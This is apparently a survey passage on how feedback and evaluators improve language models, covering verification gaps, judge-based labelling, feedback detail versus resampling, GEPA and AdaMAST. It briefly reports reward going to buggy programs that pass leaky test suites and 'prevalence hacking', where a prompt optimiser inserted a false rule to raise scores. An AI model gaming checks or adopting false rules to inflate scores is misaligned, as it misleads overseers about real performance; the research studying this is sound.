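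Some errors that depend on the output do not spread this way. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programs that passed weak test suites but failed stricter ones, and found that their share of the rewards did not grow during training. Still, close to half of the reward for such programs went to those with real bugs, mostly on tasks that the researchers could identify in advance. A high average J can hide these tasks. GRPO compares answers to the same task, so an evaluator can still train the model toward wrong answers on a task where its J is negative.

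### The generation-verification gap

When no program can check the output, the generator often evaluates its own outputs, and it can then improve only if it can tell the good ones from the bad. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure this ability by the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy of the outputs after weighting them by the evaluator's scores, minus their accuracy before weighting. With a yes-or-no evaluator, the weighting discards the rejected outputs.

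Suppose half the outputs are good. The strict evaluator leaves only good ones, a gap of 50 points. The lenient evaluator leaves 90 good outputs out of 120, or 75 per cent, a gap of 25 points. For a single task, the gap is

*g*(1 − *g*)J / *q*,

where *q* is the share of outputs that the evaluator accepts. Two evaluators with the same J can therefore be unequally useful for choosing training data. The formula also shows that even a perfect evaluator can't help if all the outputs are bad.

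The usual reason to expect a positive gap is that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Song and colleagues tested this on models from 2024 and earlier, sampling 128 answers per question. On factual questions, the gap was below one point for every size of Qwen2 model they tested, even though the largest answered 41 per cent correctly. The researchers suggest that a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either.

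On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models had a substantial gap, even though checking a completed grid is much easier than solving the puzzle. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model went from 8.8 per cent to about 26 per cent after filtering, while the 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing. A task that is easy to check in principle may still be too hard for a particular model to check. These figures are old, and current models may well have large gaps where those models had none.

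Song and colleagues also paired different models as generator and evaluator. The gap grew with a stronger evaluator and shrank with a stronger generator, whose errors were harder to spot. When they trained a model repeatedly on its own filtered answers to school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Some models improved by more than the gap in the first round, but only because they had learned to put their answers in the required format.

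### How many trusted labels a judge can replace

A developer also needs to know how often the generator is right. Trusted labels, for example from experts, are expensive, so the developer can collect a few and use a judge to grade many outputs. The judge's pass rate may be biased, but the developer can correct it by averaging the trusted label minus the judge's verdict over the outputs that have both, then adding that average to the judge's pass rate on the many outputs.

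Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on what such corrections can save. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, no unbiased method can make the trusted labels worth more than 1/(1 − ρ²) times their number, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdict and the truth. In the notation used above,

ρ² = J²*g*(1 − *g*) / (*q*(1 − *q*)).

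In the running example, 68 per cent of the outputs were good, the evaluator accepted 70 per cent and J was 0.80. This makes ρ² about 0.66, so each trusted label could provide nearly as much information as three.

The saving is smaller for a strong generator. Dorner and colleagues proved that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the generator is right. The judge can then at best halve the number of trusted labels needed. The proof assumes the developer chooses the outputs to label at random. Larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than the task, because the judge can then agree with the truth more often than the generator succeeds.

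On the knowledge test MMLU and the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, the best possible saving from yes-or-no verdicts was below a factor of two for nearly every pairing of judge and model. The exceptions were pairings in which leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

High agreement with the truth does not guarantee a large saving in trusted labels. If the generator in the running example improves until 96 per cent of its outputs are good, and the judge's error rates stay the same, the judge's agreement with the truth rises from 92 to 95 per cent because it seldom misgrades good outputs. But the possible saving falls from a factor of 3.0 to about 1.5, so a measurement that needed 1,000 trusted labels without the judge would still need about 650 with it. J is still 0.80, so the judge's verdicts could still be useful for training.

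## Controlled experiments on revising a single answer

In theory, telling the generator where its first mistake is can cut the number of attempts needed for a hard task from hundreds to about a dozen, provided the generator can use the information. Researchers test this by varying how much information the feedback on a failed answer contains, while keeping the task and the generator fixed. The most demanding comparison is with blind resampling.

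### A verdict, the first error or every error

An early experiment found that the amount of detail in the feedback made surprisingly little difference. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4, then a leading model, 100 problems in each of four domains. In the Game of 24, the model uses arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24. In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two linked points match. In Blocksworld, it plans moves to rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same planning problem with the familiar words replaced by unrelated ones, such as "succumb" for one of the actions.

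A program checked each attempt and was always correct. The simplest feedback after a failure was only that the answer was wrong. A fuller version included the first error, such as two linked points that were both red, and the fullest listed every error. GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds and saw all its earlier attempts with the feedback on them. For resampling, the researchers repeatedly sent the original prompt until the program accepted an answer or the attempts ran out. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

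| Domain | Single answer | Verdict | First error | All errors | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

In three of the four domains, adding the first error to the verdict changed the result by two points or less, which is well within chance for 100 problems. Fifteen fresh attempts did about as well as 15 rounds with a verdict. Fresh attempts also cost less, so 25 of them are a reasonable comparison for 15 rounds of feedback. In that comparison, fresh attempts beat every form of feedback in every domain except Blocksworld.

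When Stechly and colleagues dropped the program that recognised good answers and instead took the most common of 15 answers, GPT-4 solved 6, 14, 42 and 4 per cent of the problems, hardly more than with a single answer. Most of the gain therefore came from making many attempts and having a reliable way to pick out a correct one.

In Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the success rate from 60 to 87 per cent, a difference of more than four standard errors, while 25 fresh attempts reached only 72 per cent. This is a large exception to the researchers' summary that the three levels of feedback differed very little.

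Mystery Blocksworld suggests why. Its error messages have the same form and precision, identifying the step that cannot run and the condition it lacks, yet they did not help. GPT-4 could presumably use its knowledge of blocks to repair an ordinary plan, but had no similar knowledge to use when the words were meaningless. Graph colouring is difficult for a different reason, which is that recolouring one point to remove a clash can create another clash elsewhere. Knowing where one error is therefore does not bring the model much closer to a colouring with no clashes.

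### Naming an unmet requirement

Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, studied tasks in which the generator has to discover what the user wants. In one, it recommends films to a user with unstated preferences. The others include a version of Twenty Questions and a similar game of deducing the identity of a thing. Feedback came in three forms:

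- ordinary text, such as "I wanted something from the 90s";
- a yes-or-no signal that discards the rest of the text;
- a named requirement in a standard format, such as "year = 1990s".

The researchers tried three ways of prompting the generator, a small model called Qwen3-4B. Direct prompting just adds the feedback to the prompt. Reflexion has the model write notes on its failures for later attempts, and Self-Refine has it revise its answer using the feedback. The table gives percentage success rates, each from 100 runs.

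| Task | Method | Ordinary text | Yes-or-no signal | Named requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Direct | 17 | 27 | 40 |
| Films | Reflexion | 26 | 35 | 42 |
| Films | Self-Refine | 21 | 26 | 32 |
| Twenty Questions | Direct | 12 | 43 | 100 |
| Twenty Questions | Reflexion | 11 | 29 | 100 |
| Twenty Questions | Self-Refine | 73 | 19 | 100 |
| Deduction game | Direct | 43 | 84 | 100 |
| Deduction game | Reflexion | 55 | 69 | 100 |
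| Deduction game | Self-Refine | 78 | 40 | 100 |

Success rose in seven of the nine comparisons when a yes-or-no signal replaced the text. On Twenty Questions, Self-Refine fell from 73 to 19 per cent, which Li and colleagues take as a sign of how useful the text was, but direct prompting and Reflexion improved. With ordinary text, those two methods had done worse than random guessing, which succeeded 41 per cent of the time. The text contained more information than the yes-or-no signal, but a small model may have drawn the wrong conclusions from it.

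Naming the requirement gave the best result in all nine comparisons. However, feedback such as "year = 1990s" partly corrects the error as well as identifying it. In Twenty Questions, a few such facts leave hardly any candidates, so a score of 100 per cent does not show that the model can work out how to correct an error.

Detailed feedback also beat resampling on the film task. With 20 recommendations allowed, a perfect selector found an acceptable one among fresh recommendations in 17 per cent of runs. The best prompting method with named requirements reached 42 per cent, and TRACE, the researchers' own method, reached 73 per cent. With 60 recommendations, the figures were 21, 48 and 86 per cent.

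These results differ from GPT-4's because of what the prompts contain. The Game of 24 prompt states the whole task, so an error message contains nothing the model could not work out from the prompt. The film prompt leaves out the user's preferences, which only the feedback supplies. Kamoi and colleagues' warning about weak first prompts applies here, because some of the benefit comes from finally stating the task. This helps when a user cannot state every preference in advance, but the benefit does not carry over to a task whose requirements are already in the prompt.

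### Editing the failed answer or starting again

A generator can use an explanation to patch the failed answer or to write a new one. *VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) compared the two. GPT-4o answered questions in mathematics, logic and common sense, and a verifying agent, also built on GPT-4o, checked the answers with tools such as a Python interpreter, a logic solver and a search engine. For each answer that the agent rejected, the generator received the verdict alone, the verdict with a reason, or the verdict with a reason and a suggested fix. The table gives percentage accuracy over all questions.

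| Use of feedback | Content | Mathematics | Logic | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.4 | 75.3 | 84.3 |
| New answer | Verdict | 69.7 | 76.0 | 84.3 |
| New answer | Verdict and reason | 74.9 | 77.0 | 85.6 |
| New answer | Verdict, reason and fix | 73.4 | 77.6 | 86.0 |
| Edited answer | Verdict | 71.7 | 77.3 | 84.7 |
| Edited answer | Verdict and reason | 72.3 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| Edited answer | Verdict, reason and fix | 72.6 | 74.3 | 83.8 |

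When GPT-4o wrote a new answer, a reason helped in all three subjects, most of all in mathematics. When it edited the old answer, more detail helped slightly in mathematics but lowered accuracy in logic by up to three points, to below its starting level. For that to happen, the agent must have rejected some correct answers and the edits must have made them wrong. The differences in common sense are small and may be due to chance.

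Han and colleagues also ran a resampling experiment, but did not compare it with these results. GPT-4o produced new answers, without reading any feedback, until the same agent accepted one. It scored 74.0 per cent in mathematics, 77.3 in logic and 86.0 in common sense, using fewer than two answers per question on average. Each score is within a point of the best result with feedback in that subject. The comparison is only suggestive because the experiments may have allowed different numbers of retries, but a large benefit from the explanations themselves seems unlikely.

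In *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models*, de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) directly compared repairing a failed answer with starting over. They asked models to design formulas that computers use to approximate differential equations. The model chose a formula's structure, one program calculated the coefficients, and another tested the result. After some failures, selected at random, the model was offered the chance to repair its proposal using a diagnosis. The testing program accepted 20 of 42 repairs (48 per cent) and 25 of 55 fresh proposals (45 per cent).

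With so few cases, the margin of error on the difference is about 20 points either way, so diagnosis may still have a useful benefit. The failures may explain why repair was hard. In 638 proposals, no coefficients could satisfy the requirements and the researchers could identify the conflicting group of equations. In 637 of them it was the same group, which links all parts of the design. The diagnosis was therefore precise but, as with a clash in graph colouring, it didn't identify a single place to make the repair.

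Detail appeared to help more when it described many past attempts. The testing program accepted 55.0 per cent of proposals when the model was given full measurements of earlier attempts, 26.7 per cent when it was given only their structures, and 16.7 per cent when it was given no record of them. De Curtò and de Zarzà caution that this comparison is not fully causal, because the conditions also differed in which models filled which roles and when. If the effect is real, the measurements helped the models choose promising new designs, although a diagnosis did not help them repair an existing one.

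Experiments without a resampling condition are harder to interpret. *MATHCONSTRUCT* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) uses competition problems whose answer is a mathematical object with given properties. One problem requires a 10-by-10 table of numbers with zeros on the diagonal, positive numbers everywhere else, and a rank (the number of independent rows) of at most 3. A program checks the object and reports why it fails, for example because the rank is too high.

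With these explanations, OpenAI's o3-mini solved 66.94 per cent of the problems, compared with 60.54 per cent when it received help only with answers that the software could not read. The 6.4-point gain combines the effects of a reliable verdict, an explanation and further attempts. A condition with only the verdict would have isolated the explanation's effect. Changing the model made a much larger difference, with Balunović and colleagues later reporting a score of 82.0 per cent for GPT-5.

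### Short counterexamples in program repair

Software tests produce especially informative feedback, because a failed test gives an exact input on which the program goes wrong. In *PGS*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked how best to present such a failure. Suppose a sorting program receives 3, 1, 2 and returns 1, 3, 2. Ordinary test feedback gives the input, the expected output and the actual output. Property-based feedback instead gives the general rule that the program broke, here that each number must be at least as large as the one before it.

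The researchers presented the same failures in both ways and allowed one revision. They highlight a result on the hardest problems in the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, where the success rate was 28.1 per cent before revision, 32.0 per cent after ordinary test feedback and 36.2 per cent after property-based feedback. Both groups had one extra attempt, so the extra attempt cannot explain the difference of about four points between them. It could explain some or all of the gain from ordinary test feedback, since no group revised its program without feedback.

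A rule probably helps because it covers more than one case and gives the model no answer to copy. A model that sees only the expected output can add a special case for 3, 1, 2 and leave the fault in place.

The second experiment varied the length of the counterexample, the input that exposes the fault. For each faulty program, He and colleagues collected many such inputs and showed the model the shortest, the median or the longest. On average across three models, the shortest did best on all six sets of problems. On the easiest LiveCodeBench problems, it raised the success rate by 13.2 points over the unrevised programs, compared with 9.1 points for the longest. On the other five sets, the shortest beat the longest by only 0.4 to 1.8 points. The longest counterexample still brought at least half the gain of the shortest on every set.

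The full PGS system repeats this cycle up to five times and also generates new inputs to look for faults. This search matters as much as the wording of the feedback, because a visible test that a faulty program passes gives the system no failure to explain. Among programs in the HumanEval benchmark that had failed its hidden tests, repair based on the visible tests fixed 23.1 per cent, PGS fixed 53.8 per cent, and feedback from all the hidden tests fixed 76.9 per cent.

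In *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026) had models propose loop invariants for program proofs. These are statements that stay true each time a program repeats a block of code. A proof checker tested each proposal. Adding the checker's long, raw counterexamples to the next prompt did not help and often made results worse, particularly with smaller models. The paper gives no figures for this, so it is weaker evidence than the measured comparisons.

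Instead, they broke each proposal into its parts and gave the model three short lists: the parts the checker had proved, those it had disproved, and those it had failed to decide. In one example, a model proposed that *y* is 0 and that either *x* is 1 or *x* + *y* is 11. The checker disproved the first part, since *y* could start with any value, but proved the second, which was enough to complete the proof. The system did not have to ask the model to find and keep the useful part.

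Pirzada and colleagues suggest that the counterexamples made the prompt longer without adding useful information beyond the list of disproved parts. This is compatible with the PGS results, where the counterexample was a single small input and the model had no shorter summary of the failure.

### Error categories or scores

Failures in open-ended writing rarely come with a counterexample, so the feedback has to describe qualities such as fairness or relevance. *FINEST* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of giving such feedback on 3,000 answers to sensitive questions about Korean society. GPT-4o wrote the feedback and then revised the answers.

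Error-based feedback listed each faulty sentence with a category, such as "off-focus" or "repetition", and a brief explanation. Score-based feedback gave marks from 1 to 7 for content, logic and appropriateness, each with a written justification. Content covered harmful or one-sided statements, and appropriateness covered whether the answer addressed the question. In two other conditions, GPT-4o revised the answers with only the category definitions or with no guidance. The table shows how much each condition reduced the share of sentences with errors.

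| Guidance for the revision | Content | Logic | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| Definitions only | 34.7% | 6.6% | 13.7% |
| Errors by category | 38.2% | 12.4% | 24.2% |
| Scores with justifications | 29.1% | 15.7% | 33.1% |

The categories worked better for content, while the scores worked better for logic and appropriateness. One plausible reason is that a one-sided statement is usually in a particular sentence, while failing to answer the question is a fault of the whole response. In one example, the error-based feedback had to mark every sentence as unresponsive. However, the written justifications that came with the scores often described the same errors as the categories, so the experiment did not compare categories with numbers alone.

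For content, the definitions alone produced most of the improvement and helped more than the scores did. GPT-4o evidently benefited more from the criteria than from a diagnosis of the particular answer. A developer could get most of that benefit by putting the criteria in the first prompt, without evaluating each answer.

GPT-4o also graded the revisions, using the same taxonomy that had guided them, so these results may partly reflect its own biases. Professional annotators compared 150 original answers with their score-based revisions and preferred the revisions 88.0 per cent of the time, which is good evidence that these revisions were better. But the annotators did not see the error-based or unguided revisions, so the ranking of the forms of feedback depends only on GPT-4o's grades. Oh and colleagues also found that revision could make good answers worse.

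### When the feedback is wrong

Detailed feedback can be wrong in more ways than a verdict can, a common problem that experiments with a perfect verifier leave out. Oh and colleagues read a sample of GPT-4o's feedback and judged about a fifth of it unacceptable. In the study by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4's critiques of graph colourings often mentioned links that did not exist.

When a good answer is wrongly rejected, the model has to make at least one more attempt, and a mistaken reason for the rejection can steer that attempt in the wrong direction. This may have happened in the VerifiAgent study, where GPT-4o edited its answers to logic questions. Its accuracy was 77.3 per cent when it received only a verdict and 74.7 per cent when it also received a reason.

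To measure the effect of false details, Li and colleagues replaced a share of the named requirements in the film task with false ones of the same type, such as the wrong decade. TRACE tests each named requirement before adopting it. It recommends several films that would satisfy the requirement and adopts the requirement only if no reply contradicts it. A simpler method adopts each requirement as soon as it appears.

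| Share of requirements falsified | TRACE | Immediate adoption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 23% |
| 20 per cent | 74% | 16% |
| 50 per cent | 60% | 8% |

Testing each requirement before adopting it made the system much more robust and helped even when the researchers had planted no errors. However, the tests use up recommendations, and they can check an evaluator's explanations only if the evaluator spots contradictions reliably. In a version of TRACE that received no named requirements, replacing the fixed rules for spotting contradictions with a language model reduced the share of runs that found any acceptable recommendation from 57 to 21 per cent.

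### When the model cannot use correct feedback

Correct feedback does not always lead a model to a correct answer. *Feedback Friction* (2025) used the term in its title for a model's failure to take in good external feedback. In its experiments, a second model with access to nearly complete correct answers wrote targeted feedback on each wrong attempt, and the first model tried again. Even strong models of the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, stayed below the accuracy that such feedback should have made possible. Making the answers more random and excluding earlier wrong answers both helped, but did not close the gap.

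A model can understand a requirement without meeting it, as a travel-planning experiment by Li and colleagues illustrates. They ran TRACE with two models on the same 50 requests. The system correctly identified all the user's requirements in 84 per cent of cases with Qwen3-4B and 86 per cent with the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But only 16 per cent of Qwen's final plans passed every check, compared with 90 per cent of DeepSeek's. Better feedback about the requirements could have helped Qwen only a little, because it had already identified nearly all of them.

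Models can differ even in how well they use simple messages about format. In MATHCONSTRUCT, o3-mini often gave answers that the software could not read, and its accuracy rose by 15 per cent after it received messages explaining the problem. Such messages did not lead QwQ, another reasoning model, to give readable answers more often.

These experiments support detailed feedback under fairly narrow conditions. There is strong evidence that the feedback must be correct and that the model must be capable of making the repair. It also helps if the error can be fixed locally, as in Blocksworld but not in graph colouring. The evidence for keeping feedback short is weaker, since the measured effects were mostly small. "Replace 3 June with 13 June" meets all four conditions, whereas a long critique of how the library notice is organised may meet none of them. When the prompt already states the whole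 task and a reliable verifier is available, detailed feedback has often failed to beat a few fresh attempts, which take little compute.

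## Controlled experiments on rewriting prompts and agents

A prompt applies to every task, so one edit can fix many failures at once or break outputs that used to pass. Two systems, GEPA and AdaMAST, achieved sizeable gains by giving an editor detailed feedback. But when other researchers gave the editor false or irrelevant feedback, the results often hardly changed.

### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

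GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) improves systems made up of one or more modules, each a language-model call with its own prompt. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that changes only the prompts, not the model's weights. The loop starts with a pool containing one candidate, the original system, and splits the available tasks into a feedback set and a validation set. Each round has five steps.

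1. GEPA picks a candidate from the pool and one of its modules, taking the modules in turn.
2. It runs the candidate on three tasks from the feedback set and collects a score and a textual trace for each. The trace contains the module's inputs, outputs and reasoning, along with any text the grader produced, such as a compiler error or a list of failed criteria.
3. A language model reads the module's prompt and this material, reflects on what went right or wrong, and writes a new prompt.
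4. GEPA runs the new version on the same three tasks and discards it if the score does not rise.
5. If the score does rise, the new version joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on every validation task.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

"Pareto" refers to how GEPA picks a candidate in step 1. GEPA records which candidates have the best score on each validation task. It drops a candidate if another scores at least as well on every task and better on at least one, then picks at random from the rest, favouring those that lead on more tasks. This is meant to keep the search from getting stuck refining one idea, which tends to happen when it always edits the best candidate so far. In the running example, a prompt good at length limits and another good at factual accuracy could both stay in the pool, even if one had a much better average.

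On HotpotQA, whose questions require several Wikipedia articles, the feedback lists the relevant articles the system has not yet found. On IFBench, the instruction-following test by Pyatkin and colleagues, it lists which constraints the answer met and which it broke. One HotpotQA module began with the prompt "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA replaced this with about a page of instructions for using the second search to find documents the first one missed. In one of the prompt's examples, the summary covers a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the module should search for the region.

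### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm described earlier, on the model Qwen3 8B. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts (scored runs of the system) on each benchmark, while GEPA had about 1,800 to 7,100. The table gives test scores.

| Benchmark | Before | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
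| HoVer (finding evidence for a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (keeping private details from an outside model) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

Most of GEPA's lead over GRPO comes from the two benchmarks that involve finding documents. Its lead is about eight of 294 problems on IFBench and less than one question on LiveBench-Math. GRPO did better on AIME.

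The two methods also had different information. GRPO received only scores, whereas GEPA's editor was told which articles were missing. The editor was also instructed to put specialised facts about the task into the new prompt. Kamoi and colleagues' warning about weak first prompts applies here, because a one-line prompt leaves many such facts to add. GEPA's prompts for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0 to 62.0, close to the 65.2 it reached with prompts optimised for it. This suggests that the prompts mostly explained the task and did little to correct mistakes peculiar to Qwen.

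How GEPA selects candidates to edit accounts for much of its gain. When Agrawal and colleagues kept the reflection step but always edited the best candidate so far, the average gain on four of the benchmarks fell from 12.4 points to 6.1. GEPA also spent most of its rollouts on scoring candidates, and needed only 79 to 737 rollouts on the feedback set to reach its best prompts. On GPT-4.1 Mini, two rival optimisers, Trace and TextGrad, had the same scoring rules, much the same feedback and a similar budget, but gained 3.3 and 6.1 points respectively, compared with GEPA's 12.2. These results are good evidence for the loop as a whole, but they cannot establish how much the diagnoses contributed, because no condition gave GEPA's editor false or shuffled feedback.

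### How AdaMAST builds and uses failure categories

*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) describes AdaMAST, which builds a taxonomy of an agent's recurring failures from the agent's own traces, without human labels. AdaMAST gives each type of failure a fixed name and reuses it, whereas GEPA's editor writes a new diagnosis in every round.

First, a language model reads a sample of traces and identifies the subject matter, the roles of the agents and recurring patterns such as repeated tool calls. It then proposes three kinds of category: faults in the software that runs the agents, faults of a particular role such as the checker, and mistakes about the subject. Next, it merges duplicates and drops categories that lack evidence in the traces. Finally, four language models apply the draft categories to new traces, first separately and then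 with discussion. If their agreement on the broad kind of failure is below a kappa of 0.75, AdaMAST revises the categories and tries again, for up to five rounds.

The median taxonomy has 20 categories. One is "premature reasoning truncation", in which an agent stops partway through a calculation and gives an intermediate value as its answer.

Agreement among models shows only that they apply the categories consistently, so Cemri and colleagues also compared the models' labels with the human experts' annotations in TRAIL. Models using AdaMAST's categories agreed with the experts on the broad area of failure with a kappa of 0.68, versus 0.52 when they used TRAIL's own categories. Agreement on TRAIL's 20 detailed categories was only about 0.34.

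The taxonomy's first use is in search, where a program called AdaEvolve repeatedly rewrites an agent system's code and keeps the versions that score well. In the standard version, the model that rewrites the code receives a free-text reflection. In the AdaMAST version, it receives the names of the parent system's failure categories, quotations from the traces as evidence, and patterns that recur across problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after the search.

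| Benchmark | Problems | Before search | Free text | AdaMAST | Searches per method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 655 | 84.6 | 87.9 | 91.9 | 1 |
| Frontier-CS | 132 | 20.8 | 26.0 | 32.7 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 40 | 21.3 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 2 |
| TheoremQA | 30 | 39.0 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 4 |
| DROP | 30 | 80.3 | 88.2 | 91.7 | 5 |

On OlympiadBench, AdaMAST and free text differed by 26 problems. A third search, using MAST's fixed categories, reached 89.5 per cent. With 655 problems, chance in the final test is unlikely to explain the whole gap between AdaMAST and free text. But each figure comes from a single search, and another search could have given a different result.

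The OlympiadBench searches also differed in length. The free-text search ended after 26 iterations, while AdaMAST's ran for 97, with its last two jumps in score at iterations 69 and 89. AdaMAST was already ahead by iteration 10, but only by 8 to 6 on the 20 problems that guided the search, so some of the final difference may come from the extra iterations. In a repeat with a Gemini model and three searches per method, AdaMAST was ahead on all four benchmarks tested, so the overall pattern is less likely to be due to a lucky search.

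In another experiment on TheoremQA, Cemri and colleagues changed only the form of the diagnosis. The average score over three searches was 56.7 per cent with named categories, 61.1 per cent with a prose summary and 56.7 per cent with raw excerpts from the traces. These differences are within the variation between searches, so there is no sign that the category format helped. The diagnosis's position seemed to matter more. Moving it from the end of the evaluation results to the system message lowered the score from 63.3 to 46.7 per cent, although this comparison used one search for each position.

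### Categories for running agents and for choosing between attempts

AdaMAST can also guide an agent while it works. The agent has the taxonomy in its context and pauses at set points, such as after its first edits and before it submits an answer. At each pause, it compares its recent steps with the categories and repairs any failures it finds.

Cemri and colleagues tested this on 50 software bugs from SWE-bench, using GPT-5 in a system called SWE-agent. The agent fixed 50 per cent of the bugs without reflection, 60 per cent with free-text reflection, 68 per cent with MAST's fixed categories and 70 per cent with AdaMAST's induced categories. They ran each condition only once. The agent fixed one more bug with AdaMAST than with MAST, and five more than with free-text reflection. The five-bug difference is about one standard error if the runs are treated as independent samples.

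The evidence from Claude Code, another coding agent, is somewhat stronger. Using the model Claude Haiku 4.5, it attempted the same 50 bugs in three runs and fixed an average of 64.0 per cent without a taxonomy, 67.3 per cent with MAST and 70.7 per cent with AdaMAST. AdaMAST beat the plain agent in every run, by 10, 8 and 2 percentage points. Cemri and colleagues say that AdaMAST turned occasional fixes into reliable ones, but the number of bugs fixed in all three runs rose only from 27 without it to 28 with it.

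The plain agent also lacked the extra pauses for checking, which might help by themselves. A test on OfficeQA Pro, a set of questions about documents, controlled for this by giving both agents the same pauses and opportunities for repair. The agent with the taxonomy answered 69 of 133 questions correctly, and the other answered 59. Each agent ran only once, and a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

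In the third use, each failure category becomes a check, and a selector uses these checks to choose the best of five finished attempts at a task. On the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, this raised one agent's success rate from 61.8 to 73.0 per cent. The rate was 68.5 per cent with MAST's categories, but 74.2 per cent with categories that AdaMAST had derived from olympiad mathematics, even though the tasks were the same computer tasks. The selector could also use simple features of the log, such as error counts, which probably explains why even irrelevant categories worked.

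### Wrong answers as feedback

Melcer and colleagues tested whether feedback needs to be correct. They studied optimisers based on textual gradients, which use three successive requests to have a language model describe how the answer should change to earn a better evaluation, describe how the prompt should change to produce such an answer, and write a new prompt. This process is based on an analogy with the chain rule in calculus, which training algorithms use to trace an error back to the weights that caused it. If the analogy holds, wrong answers in the training data should lead to worse prompts.

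The experiment used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three benchmarks. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, Web of Lies contains logic puzzles about who is telling the truth, and Multistep Arithmetic uses invented operations. Each optimisation had ten steps, with three training questions per step. In the wrong-answer condition, the feedback contained an incorrect answer labelled as correct. For GPQA this was the next option in the list, for Web of Lies a random answer, and for arithmetic the correct number plus a random whole number between −10 and 10.

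Melcer and colleagues ran 30 trials per condition in which each new prompt automatically replaced the old one. They ran five more per condition in which the optimiser wrote three new prompts at each step and used a validation set to choose between them. Wrong answers caused no statistically significant loss in any of the 12 comparisons with correct answers.

The strength of this evidence depends on statistical power, the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. For a large effect, equal to 0.8 standard deviations of the scores across trials, the power was 0.79 with 30 trials and 0.12 with five. The 30-trial comparisons would probably have detected a large loss but could have missed a modest one. The five-trial comparisons provide almost no information on their own.

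Leaving the answers out did hurt in one case: on Web of Lies, the 30-trial runs did significantly worse without answers than with correct ones. Melcer and colleagues think the optimisers mainly learn about format and general strategy, such as reasoning step by step or not answering "unknown". Even from a random answer, the optimiser could learn that "unknown" is usually wrong.

Some of the benefit of rewriting prompts needed no feedback. Asking Claude to improve the prompt without showing it any questions raised scores on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic. But optimisers that read training questions and the model's answers did better on Web of Lies and Multistep Arithmetic, so the examples contained useful information.

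One of the best prompts for Web of Lies came from incorrect feedback. A critic model classified all three people in a puzzle as truthful, when it was impossible to determine whether one of them was. In response, the editor added a rule to the prompt that these puzzles always have definite answers. The rule is false, but it raised the score because the generator was usually wrong when it answered "unknown". Melcer and colleagues call this "prevalence hacking", since the prompt sacrifices accuracy on a rare type of answer to improve it on the common ones.

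They also ran trials on this benchmark to find out why a validation set helps. Choosing among five new prompts at each step significantly improved results over no validation, but testing a single new prompt and keeping it only if it was better did not. The benefit seems to have come mainly from having more prompts to choose from, as in the resampling experiments on single answers.

A wrong answer also makes only part of the feedback false, since the editor still reads a real question and the model's real reasoning. *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) describes a similar effect in conversations. The researchers reversed 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the external success signals and found that separate comments on each turn partly made up for the errors.

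### What 145 edits to a coding agent repaired

Another way to test the feedback is to check whether an edit repairs the failure that prompted it. He did this with public logs from six runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which edits a coding agent's own code. For most edits, the system draws one of the agent's failed tasks at random. OpenAI's o1 reads the log and the hidden test results, then proposes an improvement that should not be specific to that task. The coding agent that carries out the proposal never sees the failure.

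In 145 cases, the edited agent worked and retried the chosen task, succeeding in 12 (8.3 per cent). The average repair rate for the parent agent's other failures was 11.6 per cent.

He used the random draw to test whether this difference could be due to chance. If an edit repairs 6 of the parent's 50 failures, and the failure shown had no influence on the edit, there is a 12 per cent chance that the failure shown was one of the 6, because the system was equally likely to draw any of the 50. Adding up these chances for all 145 edits gives 16.4 expected repairs of the failure shown, compared with the 12 observed. The test requires no assumption about which tasks are hard.

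To measure the evidence, He treated the test as a series of bets. A gambler who started with 1 unit and bet at fair odds that each edit would repair its target would have ended with 0.15 units, but would have needed at least 20 for the evidence to reach the usual 5 per cent level. Showing the failure is unlikely to have had a large influence, because a standard version of the test would have detected an increase of 8 percentage points in its chance of repair 89 per cent of the time.

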